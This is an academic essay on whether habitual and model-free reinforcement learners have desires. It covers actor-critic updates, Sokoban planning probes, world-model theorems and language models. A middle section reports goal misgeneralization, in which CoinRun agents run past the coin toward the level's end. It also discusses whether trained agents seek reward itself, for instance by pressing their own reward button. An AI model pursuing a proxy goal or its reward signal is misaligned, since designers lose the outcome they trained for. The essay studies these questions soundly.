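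They offer this as a theory of habit, not of desire, and it gives only limited help to someone who wants to equate the two. A robot that heads for the light need not want it, since the same mechanism would have kept the robot circling or running away if it had started differently. The familiar pattern is a better candidate for what the robot desires, because the robot returns to it after a push. But a path across a field also lasts because people keep using it, and the path has no desires. Unlike the path, the robot steers itself back, but only by reproducing what it has done before. If something stops it from performing the pattern, the nodes fade and the habit is gone. Nothing in the model corresponds to the runner on the stairs finding a new way to do what she was used to doing.

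### Biting one's nails

Nail-biting is a hard case for Dewey because many people who do it wish they didn't. A man reading a report finds his thumb between his teeth. He thinks the habit is disgusting, his fingers are sore, and he has promised to stop. He might say he doesn't want to bite his nails, he just does it.

Aristotle mentions nail-biting in Book 7, chapter 5, at 1148b25–30, along with pulling out one's hair and eating coal or earth. He calls these morbid states, which some people have by nature and others from habit, and places them outside ordinary vice. A person who gives in to one lacks self-control only by analogy. Aristotle includes them among things that are not naturally pleasant but become so, in some cases through habit. This suggests that he would count the nail-biter as having a desire, though an abnormal one.

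The man's disapproval of biting his nails does not show that he has no desire to bite them. The self-controlled man at the dinner also disapproves of his wish for more wine, and he still has it. If people could get rid of desires by disowning them, they would not need self-control. But the nail-biter's persistence does not show that he wants to bite, because a stored tendency could move his hand to his mouth whenever he reads.

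Having him wear gloves while he reads would help show whether he wants to bite his nails. If he reads on contentedly and bites again only when the gloves come off, a trigger is enough to explain his behavior, without a desire. If he keeps thinking about his thumb and pulls off a glove after ten minutes to get at it, he wants something. The first result would be weaker evidence than the second, because gloves also hide the rough edge of the nail that might have aroused a desire.

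We could then test what he wants by giving him a nail file. If he is satisfied once the edge is smooth, he wanted a smooth nail, and biting was his usual way of getting one. If he still longs to bite the nail after filing it, he wants the biting itself, or perhaps the relief it brings. Theories that tie desire to pleasure or to what seems good can allow for this, because biting can feel good, or seem attractive for a moment, to someone who judges it bad.

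So the man who pulls off his glove to bite has an unwelcome desire, and Dewey is right that his habit is partly a matter of what he wants. The man who bites while reading contentedly may have no desire to bite at all. The same person can bite from desire on a tense afternoon and without it on a quiet evening, and do equal damage to his fingers both times.

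## Attributing desires to model-free learners

A man who bites his nails while reading contentedly has many desires, even if none of them explains the biting. An artificial learner, however, may contain only what its designers and its training put there. If its trained tendencies express no desires, it may have no desires from any other source that could explain what it does.

### An actor and a critic

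The lever agent keeps one value for each action and takes the action with the highest. Many artificial learners instead use the actor-critic design by which Stuart Dreyfus explains skill. The actor holds a tendency towards each action, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. A step of training goes like this:

1. The actor takes in the situation and selects an action by chance, with the odds favouring the stronger tendencies.
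2. The situation changes, and the system receives a reward, which may be 0.
3. The system calculates the prediction error, which is the reward plus the critic's estimate for the new situation, minus its estimate for the old one.
4. The critic moves its estimate for the old situation by a fraction of the error.
5. The actor strengthens its tendency towards the action it has just taken if the error was positive, and weakens it if the error was negative.

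Suppose an actor-critic system faces the lever. The critic corrects half of each error, and the actor adds a tenth of the error to the tendency. If P is the tendency to press and G the tendency to groom, a common rule for the odds is

chance of pressing = e^P / (e^P + e^G)

Both tendencies start at 0, so the agent is at first as likely to press as to groom. Each action ends the round, so there is no new situation whose value the agent must estimate.

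| Press | Critic's estimate before | Reward | Prediction error | Critic's estimate after | Tendency to press after | Chance of pressing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 | 1.75 | 85% |

If the agent now grooms and gets its usual reward of 2, the error is −6.75. Its tendency to groom falls, even though grooming brought a reward, because the critic's value estimate had risen above 2.

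The critic's 8.75 estimates the reward for being at the lever, not for pressing it. The actor's 1.75 doesn't estimate anything. Adding 100 to both of the actor's tendencies would not change the agent's behaviour, whereas adding 100 to the critic's estimate would make that estimate badly wrong.

### Where a desire could be

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, a desire lies in whatever makes an outcome count as a reward, so the place to look is the reward function, the rule that sets r. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, uses their theory to argue that actor-critic systems can plausibly have desires. The example is a program that moves a cart backwards and forwards to keep a pole balanced on top. (Tan simplifies the design by letting the critic's estimates feed directly into the actor's choice.)

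The reward theory requires the system to represent what it counts as a reward. Tan therefore turns to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that an inner state represents something if the system uses the state's correlation with the world to produce an outcome reliably in varied conditions, and if learning or selection has stabilised this. The trained program is reliable in this way because it rights the pole whichever way it tips. A program that always moved the cart right would succeed only if the hinge stopped the pole from tipping left.

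This is a good reason to say that the program represents the pole's tilt, but not that it uses that representation to make an upright pole rewarding. In the usual design, a programmer's function calculates the reward and sends it to the program as a number. The reward theory would apply better to a robot that recognised pellets through its own camera and set its own reward accordingly.

Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning until we know which ways of behaving the rewards rank above others. Doubling every reward would leave that ranking unchanged. A reward function can therefore express a preference, but at the start of training it is the programmer's preference, and the actor may do nothing to satisfy it.

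Pober and Haas both connect desire with expected reward, so the critic is a natural candidate for desire on their views. However, the critic in the standard design influences behaviour only by training the actor, so an engineer could delete it after training without changing the agent's behaviour.

The actor moves the agent, but its tendencies don't combine as desires do. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with one best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes might take the rat to the large cheese but miss both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route, but an actor stores something more like the routes than the goals.

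### Running past the coin

An early video-game experiment shows that a learner can keep its skills in a new setting without reliably getting what it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic networks to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently on the way.

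The critic had also gone wrong, but in a different way. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, yet the character went through all 114 times it got there. The reward function rewarded coins, the critic assigned the highest value to being at the wall, and the actor went right. If each part determined something the system wanted, the system wanted three different things, and its movements in the new levels served only the goal of going right.

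The character may not have had even the goal "go right", since it might just have had a strong tendency to move right and to jump when something was in the way. A second experiment gives better evidence of a goal. The researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then put the cheese elsewhere. The agents still went to the corner. Getting there through unfamiliar mazes takes detours, so these agents could reach the same place by many routes, which the lever agent could not do.

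Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains it better than an arbitrary policy does. They calculated that, in a small grid, a path to the goal's old position was almost certainly goal-directed by this test. Behaviour that came from memorising one route, and failed when the starting point moved, had only about a 7 percent chance of being goal-directed. The test depends only on behaviour, so a dispositional theorist could take a positive result as evidence of desire, but it doesn't show that the network represents the goal's old position as worth reaching.

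The mistake depended heavily on where the coins were placed during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better if 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got 59 percent of randomly placed coins. A program that always moved right got 55.5 percent. They then used their company's proprietary algorithm, which examined unrewarded images from the new levels and produced two hypotheses about the reward, roughly "reach the right" and "get the coin". After a person chose one and the agent trained on it, the agent got 72 percent. An agent that tried to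 satisfy both hypotheses got 65 percent.

A cached value couldn't distinguish the pellets from the sugar water because both were worth 10. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, could see both the coin and the wall, but their training gave them no reason to respond to one rather than the other. Varied training gives an agent's behaviour a more definite object without teaching the agent to plan.

### Whether the agent wants reward

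In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against the idea that all these agents want reward itself and seek coins and corners only as ways of getting it. His argument concerns model-free methods that adjust the actor directly, including the one that Langosco and colleagues used. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

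In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Later the robot learns that the button delivers reward. It could now press the button itself, but training has strengthened its tendencies to deal with rubbish, not any tendency to seek reward. If the room's walls happened to be blue, nobody would expect the robot to care about blue walls, and Turner thinks we have no better reason to expect it to care about reward.

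Training favours agents that get more reward, but Turner argues that it needn't produce agents that aim at reward, because it favours everything that reliably goes with reward just as strongly. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, selecting for getting reward also selects for putting rubbish in the bin. Evolution likewise selected people for having descendants, but most people care more about other things.

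Mathematical proofs show that some reinforcement learners end up with the policy that brings the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A person who learned as the proofs assume would inevitably become addicted to drugs, however far away they were.

This is a good argument that training on reward doesn't by itself create a desire for reward, but it doesn't show that no agent could have one. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that an agent would come to think about reward more often if doing so had led to reward. According to a comment on the post *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, programs that search through possible futures, as AlphaGo-style players do, maximise reward directly. But those programs look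 ahead, so they are weak evidence about model-free learners.

### Intentions without planning

If a trained agent doesn't desire reward, we need another way to find out what it wants. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can have intentions, even though they act in the fast, unreflective way psychologists call System 1. Their concern is partly legal. Fraud, for example, usually involves an intent to deceive, so if we refuse to look for intent in algorithms, we can't enforce some of the laws they might break.

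They start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if

1. she wants the result,
2. she believes that her action might bring it about, and
3. she acts because of that belief.

Duff's definition does not mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent could be said to desire a result if it gets more reward for that result than for others. If one action led to the result more often during training, the agent became more likely to take it, and this might count as believing that the action works and acting on that belief. They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. Their argument also doesn't independently support the claim that the agent has a desire. Duff's definition takes wanting for granted, and a reward function provides that wanting only if something like the reward theory is true.

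Under another test, proposed by Duff, a person intends an effect if, when she acts, she would consider the action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin suggest adapting this test to agents that store values by asking what would disappoint them. They don't give a formula, but a negative prediction error is the obvious measure. For example, the lever agent's error is −8.75 when the pellets stop.

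However, this kind of disappointment occurs with any shortfall in reward, whatever the cause. The switch from pellets to sugar water would not disappoint the agent, but a pellet worth 10 would if the agent had come to expect 12. Disappointment can therefore show that an action went worse than expected, but not what the action was for.

Ashton and Franklin's conclusion is more guarded than their title. They suggest that model-free agents may count as intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. They compare a trained policy to someone who has learned to solve a puzzle by handling it and can't explain her solution unless the puzzle is in front of her. A policy separated from its training environment is likewise extremely hard to interpret.

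In CoinRun's original training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together, so we can't tell from those levels which the agent intended. Moving the coin separates the two, but the evidence then comes from what the trained agent does in a new environment.

### Goals without reasons

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also relies on an agent's history, but asks whether the agent has goals. He builds on Dretske's view that learning gives behaviour its purpose, but finds it too generous. AlexNet, an image-labelling network, learned from correctly labelled examples. Through this training, an internal pattern that correlates with pandas came to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency, even though it does not pursue any goals.

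Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn to produce an action because of what the action makes possible later. AlexNet can't learn this way, because the labels it assigns don't affect which image it sees next.

The lever agent can do it if it has somewhere to go. Put it in a doorway, where it can lie down for a reward of 1 or walk to the lever for no reward. Its cached value for pressing is 8.75, and its value for walking is 0. The first time it walks,

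prediction error = 0 + 8.75 − 0 = 8.75

With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of walking rises to 4.375, so the agent now prefers walking to lying down. It walks because walking has led to a place where pressing is rewarded, though it never predicts a pellet.

Without the doorway, the agent faces a bandit problem, in which its actions bring rewards but don't change the situation it faces next. Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, so on his account the lever agent has goals only in the version with the doorway.

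Butlin attributes goals to the whole system, because it interacts with its environment over a series of steps. Parts of the system, such as a critic, can have functions, as a heart does, but not goals. The standard of success is greater total reward. By that standard, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is failing at its goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues describe it as competently pursuing a different goal.

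Butlin stresses that having a goal in his sense is not the same as having a goal in mind or acting in what psychologists call a goal-directed way. His argument makes it reasonable to say that a model-free learner's actions can succeed or fail, but it doesn't show that the learner wants anything.

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes two levels of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons, because they represent the facts that count in favour of their actions. The lever agent doesn't represent the fact that pressing brings a pellet, although that fact counts in favour of pressing and shaped the agent's training.

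Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency. A system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps us predict or understand what it does, and Dung is willing to say that such systems, including bacteria, have preferences or wants. To be highly goal-directed, a system must work out the value of its actions from their expected results. Dung says that habitual control "still manifests preferences between world states", but that only planning responds directly to what those states are worth. Acting for reasons is more demanding still, and for Dung may require the ability to reflect on one's reasons, which planning doesn't provide.

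In Dung's minimal sense, we can say that the lever agent wants pellets as long as saying so helps us predict its behaviour. After the illness, saying so no longer helps, because the agent still presses the lever but refuses the pellets.

### A policy that has stopped learning

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and then use the frozen policy. The lever agent can be frozen by setting its learning rate to zero. If this happens just after its illness, when it assigns 8.75 to pressing and 2 to grooming, the update for an unrewarded press becomes

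Q(new) = 8.75 + 0 × (0 − 8.75) = 8.75

| Choice after the illness | Learning agent: value of pressing | What it does | Frozen agent: value of pressing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | Presses | 8.75 | Presses |
| 2 | 4.375 | Presses | 8.75 | Presses |
| 3 | 2.19 | Presses | 8.75 | Presses |
| 4 | 1.09 | Grooms | 8.75 | Presses |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | Grooms | 8.75 | Presses |

An agent whose learning has been frozen will keep pressing the lever for as long as the lever works. It doesn't register a reward prediction error, because a policy that no longer learns doesn't need a reward signal, and engineers can leave out both the signal and the step that subtracts expected reward from actual reward.

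Suppose instead that the engineers had frozen the agent while it was healthy and pellets were still worth 10. It would have pressed in the same way the day before and the day after, so it would be odd if freezing it had removed a desire. Butlin's account avoids this result because it counts frozen systems as agents, since their actions still result from the right kind of learning. On the reward theory, whether the desire remains depends on how the engineers froze the agent. If pellets would still produce a learning signal that no longer changes anything, the desire may remain. If the engineers removed the reward system, they also removed the desire, although the agent's movements are the same in both cases.

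A person who lost the ability to learn would still want her lunch, and she would leave it if it smelled bad, because her desire can affect what she does without first retraining a habit. The lever-pressing agent can change its behavior only by retraining its habit. While it was learning, a drop in the value of the pellets could end its pressing after a few less rewarding trials, which gave some weak support for attributing a desire to it. Turning off its learning removes that support. The stored value and its origin in past rewards stay the same, however, so anyone who counts the value itself as a desire should say that the desire survives.

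A frozen policy can be less rigid than this one. The CoinRun agents weren't learning from the test levels, but they dodged enemies in layouts they had never seen. Researchers have since found trained networks that plan.

An engineer could record which action the frozen agent takes in every situation and train a second network to copy it from those examples. Butlin holds that the copy would not be an agent, however well it matched the original, because its own training was never sensitive to what its actions led to. This emphasis on history is easier to accept for goals, understood as standards that a history sets, than for desires. If the two machines work the same way and would do the same things in every situation, it is hard to see how one could want something now that the other doesn't.

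### How people judge an algorithm

People seem to care how a machine produces its behaviour. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught 598 people, most of whom had never programmed, a simple language for steering a robot through a maze. In two experiments, the participants watched pairs of robots alongside the programs that controlled them and chose the better program.

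In some pairs, both robots behaved the same way in the maze shown, but one program could solve many more mazes than the other. About 62 percent of choices in each experiment favoured the more general program. When the programs differed only in length, 89 percent favoured the shorter one in the first experiment and 66 percent in the second. Bigelow and Ullman conclude that people judge agents partly by their algorithms. They connect this with the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a huge table and which many people would hesitate to call intelligent.

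The participants said which program was better, not what either robot wanted, so we can't infer from their answers that people would deny desires to a cached-value agent, which also works from a table. Someone can prefer one calculator to another without thinking that either wants anything. Ashton and Franklin cite work by Markus Kneer in which ordinary people were comfortable describing algorithms as deceptive, which suggests that they will attribute intent to a machine. We still don't know whether people who call a robot purposeful would change their minds after seeing that it used a look-up table.

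### Which defences of habit carry over

Several arguments that human habits can be intentional depend on what a person knows about herself. Kalis and Ometto hold that a habitual action is intentional if the agent can say what she is doing and why, which a CoinRun agent can't do. Ashton and Franklin draw support from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that automatic actions can be intentional. But Schlosser requires that the agent could become conscious of her intention, and that she had a conscious intention at some point in the past. His argument therefore doesn't cover a game-playing network unless the network is conscious.

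Other defences depend on what else the person wants or values. Owens's Sarah tells the truth from habit, but she would stop relying on the habit if she came to think truthfulness worthless. Amaya's police officer has an intention, and habit determines how he carries it out. The woman in the car wanted to see her sister, so her turn was a slip. A pure model-free learner can't slip in this sense, because it has no intentions that its habits could go against. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it fails to do what its programmer intended, but it had no intention of its own to do otherwise.

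Engineers can interrupt a trained habit by adding what Ashton and Franklin call a shield, a component that blocks actions that would break a rule, often using a model of the world to detect them. They suggest that we could regard the shield as a second cognitive system within the agent, which would make it resemble the woman's ability to notice her mistake and turn round. But she turns round because of where she wants to go, whereas a shield enforces a restriction that someone else chose. A shield that stopped the lever agent from pressing because the pellets had become worthless would have to represent what pressing leads to and what pellets are worth. The agent as a whole would then no longer be model-free, and any desire behind its pressing would depend on the part that plans.

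Accounts based on history apply best to model-free learners, since they don't require self-knowledge or other desires. They let us say that the agent in the doorway walks to the lever for the sake of what happens there. But they give weaker support for a desire here than in the human case, because the agent's habit began with a chance press, whereas the woman plainly wanted to get to work when hers began.

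## Policy networks that learn to plan

The lever agent made no predictions while learning or choosing. Researchers call a system "model-free" because of how it learned. If an agent with a table of cached values learned without predicting, it also chooses without predicting, because the table has no place to store a prediction. The same isn't true of a policy network, because training adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, towards whatever brings more reward. If predicting results brings more reward, training may produce a network that predicts them.

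Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave an early example in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They studied recurrent networks, in which activity carries over from one moment to the next. Learning from reward slowly changed the weights, which produced a second, more efficient way of learning that relied only on the network's activity. On a two-step choice task like the one Morris and Cushman adapted, the trained network behaved like a planner.

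In DeepMind's account of this work, reward adjusts the weights and also carries information about the task. Such a network can therefore still respond to results after its weights are frozen. Unlike the frozen lever agent, a frozen recurrent network could stop pressing after a few unrewarded presses if its training had included levers that stopped giving rewards.

But a very simple system can behave like a planner on the two-step task. The previous round's first choice, screen and result have only eight possible combinations, and a table listing a fixed next choice for each would produce the planner's pattern. To show that a network plans, researchers need to test it on a harder task or examine its internal workings.

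### Boxes and targets

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on this game by an actor-critic method. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it ran through its layers several times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for a design with an explicit model.

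Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to judge planning by behaviour, and one of their tests gave the network extra time to compute before acting. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A cached value stays the same however long the agent waits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) closely followed the same design and found that the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

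### Reading a plan inside the network

Extra time might help a network in some way that doesn't involve planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network's internal workings in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their network, a version of Guez and colleagues' design, trained for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. It earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After training, it solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

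The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own steps. Since a probe might itself compute the answer from the board's layout, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board for comparison. Probes trained on three-by-three patches of squares in the network's second layer scored 0.93 to 0.94 out of 1 for each direction of push, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for those trained on patches of the same size from the raw board.

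Together, the probe's outputs for all the squares form a map of routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded this map repeatedly and saw it change before the network had made many moves. In one level, the map first showed a box taking the shortest route down a corridor, which would have blocked the player from reaching another box. It soon showed a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the map changed to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in three of their five examples.

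They also built levels that tempt a short-sighted player. The player starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward of 1 but seals off another box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra computation before its first move, but needed three extra steps of computation to do as well when the corridors were 14 squares long, as one would expect if it had to search back from the far end before moving.

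### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network's activity affects where the boxes go or only predicts it. They used 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short way. They then changed its activity by adding the pattern that a probe decodes as "never" on squares along the short way, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long way.

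| Layer changed | Player's path: probe patterns | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The map clearly guides the player's movements. The evidence for the box routes is weaker in the first layer, where random patterns also worked in nearly a third of the levels. The experiment doesn't show that the network settled on a route because of where it led, and the evidence for that comes from levels with corridors and moving walls, which the researchers built by hand. Still, no table of stored responses would explain why a new wall changes the map before the player has run into it.

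Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second network design and preliminary evidence of it in a second game. But they leave open whether other networks learn to plan in less orderly environments. Sokoban suits planning unusually well because its rules never change and the whole board is visible.

### A model hidden in a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reason to expect predictions in networks that learned without a model. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains a model of its world, however it was trained. The proof applies to worlds with fixed rules and a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The agent takes in a goal along with the situation. For every goal of up to n steps, its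 chance of success must be at least 1 − d times the best possible chance, where d is its failure rate.

In the proof, an experimenter recovers the model by giving the agent a choice between two goals and watching which it pursues. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet 70 percent of the time, but only the agent has experience of it. The agent can aim to get either at most r pellets from ten presses or more than r. A perfect agent pursues whichever outcome is more likely.

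| r | Chance of at most r pellets | Chance of more than r | What the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The agent switches between 6 and 7, which would happen only if the lever paid between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. The experimenter has learned roughly how the lever works without touching it. More presses narrow the range, and other pairs of goals reveal the rest of the world's workings. For imperfect agents, if P is the true chance that an action leads to a certain result, the estimate is off by at most

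√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

With P at 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.29 for an agent that manages goals of 11 steps and at most 0.09 for one that manages goals of 101 steps. In a simulated world of 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

This method doesn't work on an agent with one narrow task, because the experimenter can't change its goal. An agent that only wants pellets worth 10, and can otherwise groom for 2, should press whenever the lever delivers one more than 20 percent of the time. Its pressing shows only that P is above 0.2. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next moment can perform perfectly without its policy revealing any of these chances. The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network, because that network takes in no goal.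 A network can evidently learn to plan for a single task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. It also notes that the goals in the original proof only require an agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move about intelligently. Richens and colleagues point out that they proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. So their result, though broader than that of Bush and colleagues, explains less about why an agent acts.

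### Whether a planning network wants anything

The Sokoban network learned by trial and error, as the lever agent did, but it seems to choose its moves by predicting where they lead. People who argue that only behavior guided by foresight expresses desire therefore can't exclude a machine just because it learned by trial and error. Their opponents can't cite the network as an example of desire without foresight either.

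Training has given the network a tendency to search for routes whenever it sees a board, so its planning may itself count as a habit. But its next move still depends on where the possible routes lead, just as a bookkeeper who adds up figures from habit gets a total that depends on the figures.

A more serious objection is that a system can predict an outcome without valuing it. A satellite navigation system finds a route to an address and a new one when a road closes, but nobody thinks it wants to arrive. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network evaluates a route by whether it is a feasible way to get a box to a target, which concerns what is possible rather than how much a box on a target is worth. Nobody has shown that the Sokoban network assigns a value to filled targets as the lever planner does to pellets. The experimenters changed the walls, which changed what the player's actions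 would lead to but not what the result was worth. They therefore ran something like Heyes and Dickinson's test for belief, but not their test for desire.

The network would presumably fail the second test. Suppose its programmers changed the scoring so that each filled target subtracted 10 points from the score. Nothing on the board would indicate the change, so the trained network would go on ingeniously filling targets. Heyes and Dickinson's view of such cases implies that a rat can value a drink by having an out-of-date value for it. If so, being out of date is no reason to say that the network doesn't value filled targets. But a rat can update its value by tasting the drink, while the network can't update its value after training ends.

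Bush and colleagues also showed the network boards without a player, where it could do nothing, but the map of routes usually appeared anyway. Someone can solve a chess problem in a newspaper without wanting either side to win, so finding routes without a player is poor evidence that the network wants to fill the targets. But when there is a player, the network follows the routes it has found, and it finds others when a wall blocks them. On Smith's theory this comes close to a desire, at least within Sokoban. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory it isn't one, because the programmers' reward function, rather than anything in the network, made filled targets rewarding.

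### What a language model might want

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it by rewarding some of its answers. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether such a model converses with people or just produces text mechanically. He points out that people converse for reasons. They ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know the answer. If a model answers only because training has linked certain words to others, it has no such reason.

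Training a network with reinforcement doesn't settle whether it plans. Bush and colleagues compare their network with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and corrects itself partway through a problem. A model's written reasoning raises the same doubt as the map in the Sokoban network. The plan is readable, but the model might have reached the same answer without it. Researchers could check by altering a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

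In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider separately whether language models have inner representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. If they are right, a model can represent what its words will lead to, which is part of what the argument from foresight requires. But a model that has learned from human writing can represent what people want without wanting it. It may accurately predict that a tired commuter would like coffee, and if it writes "I would like coffee" itself, that is poor evidence of a desire because so many people have written the same thing.

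On one view, no sentence that a model produces expresses an attitude of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. It treats a language model as a cultural technology like a photocopier or a printing press, so that even new text gets its meaning from what people originally wrote. They defend the view at first, but then argue that it has trouble explaining novel reference. Suppose a model invents a name for a character in a story. No earlier writer used the name for that character, so it is hard to see how earlier writing could give the name its reference. Crediting the model with an intention to refer to the character would solve the problem. But intending to refer to something is very different from wanting something to happen as a result of what one writes.

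Language models take their goals from instructions, which makes them more like the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem than the Sokoban network is. The same model will write for or against a new bypass, depending on what it is asked to do, so it would be odd to say that it wanted the bypass when it wrote in favour. If it wants anything in both cases, the best candidate is to do what the user asks, or to help the user. Suppose a user asks for the fastest route to a shop, having mentioned earlier that she needs to collect a parcel there before noon, and the model can see from the shop's website that it is closed today. Giving the route would do what she asked, but telling her that the shop is closed would serve her purpose, and would be some evidence that the model was choosing its words for their effect. That evidence would be weak if the model's training had included many similar warnings.

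### Separating a stored response from a choice

Any test that resembles the training has the same problem. A network can learn a fixed response to a signal that things have changed, just as a table with eight entries can imitate a planner. A good test must therefore change the value of an outcome and put the network in a situation where a fixed response gives the wrong result.

Researchers could use Sokoban to test whether a network relies on cached values. Suppose they train a recurrent network on boards with red and blue targets, and change the value of each colour from game to game. Before each game, the network visits a separate room where stepping on coloured tiles shows what each colour is worth in that game. After training, the researchers freeze the weights. In the test, stepping on a blue tile shows that filling a blue target loses 1 point, and the network then moves to an unfamiliar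 board where it receives no rewards. A network that chose moves for their expected results would avoid the blue targets, while one that relied on cached values for its moves would fill them as before.

But so would a network that had only learned to avoid any colour that did badly in the room. The researchers could therefore add a gate to some boards that opens only when the player fills a blue target, with a red target behind it. Filling the blue target loses 1. If filling the red target is worth 10, a planner should open the gate, for a net gain of 9. If it is worth only 0.5, a planner should leave the gate shut, because going through would lose 0.5 overall. A fixed rule against blue would keep the gate shut in both cases. If there were no such gates in training, opening them only when this brought a net gain would be good evidence that the network was weighing one result against another.

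The researchers could then look inside the network for the value it assigns to red targets, as Bush and colleagues looked for routes, and lower that value directly. If the network still represented the way through the gate but no longer took it, its moves would have depended on both its prediction of the result and the value it placed on that result. That would meet the standard of foresight, even though the network had learned everything from reward.
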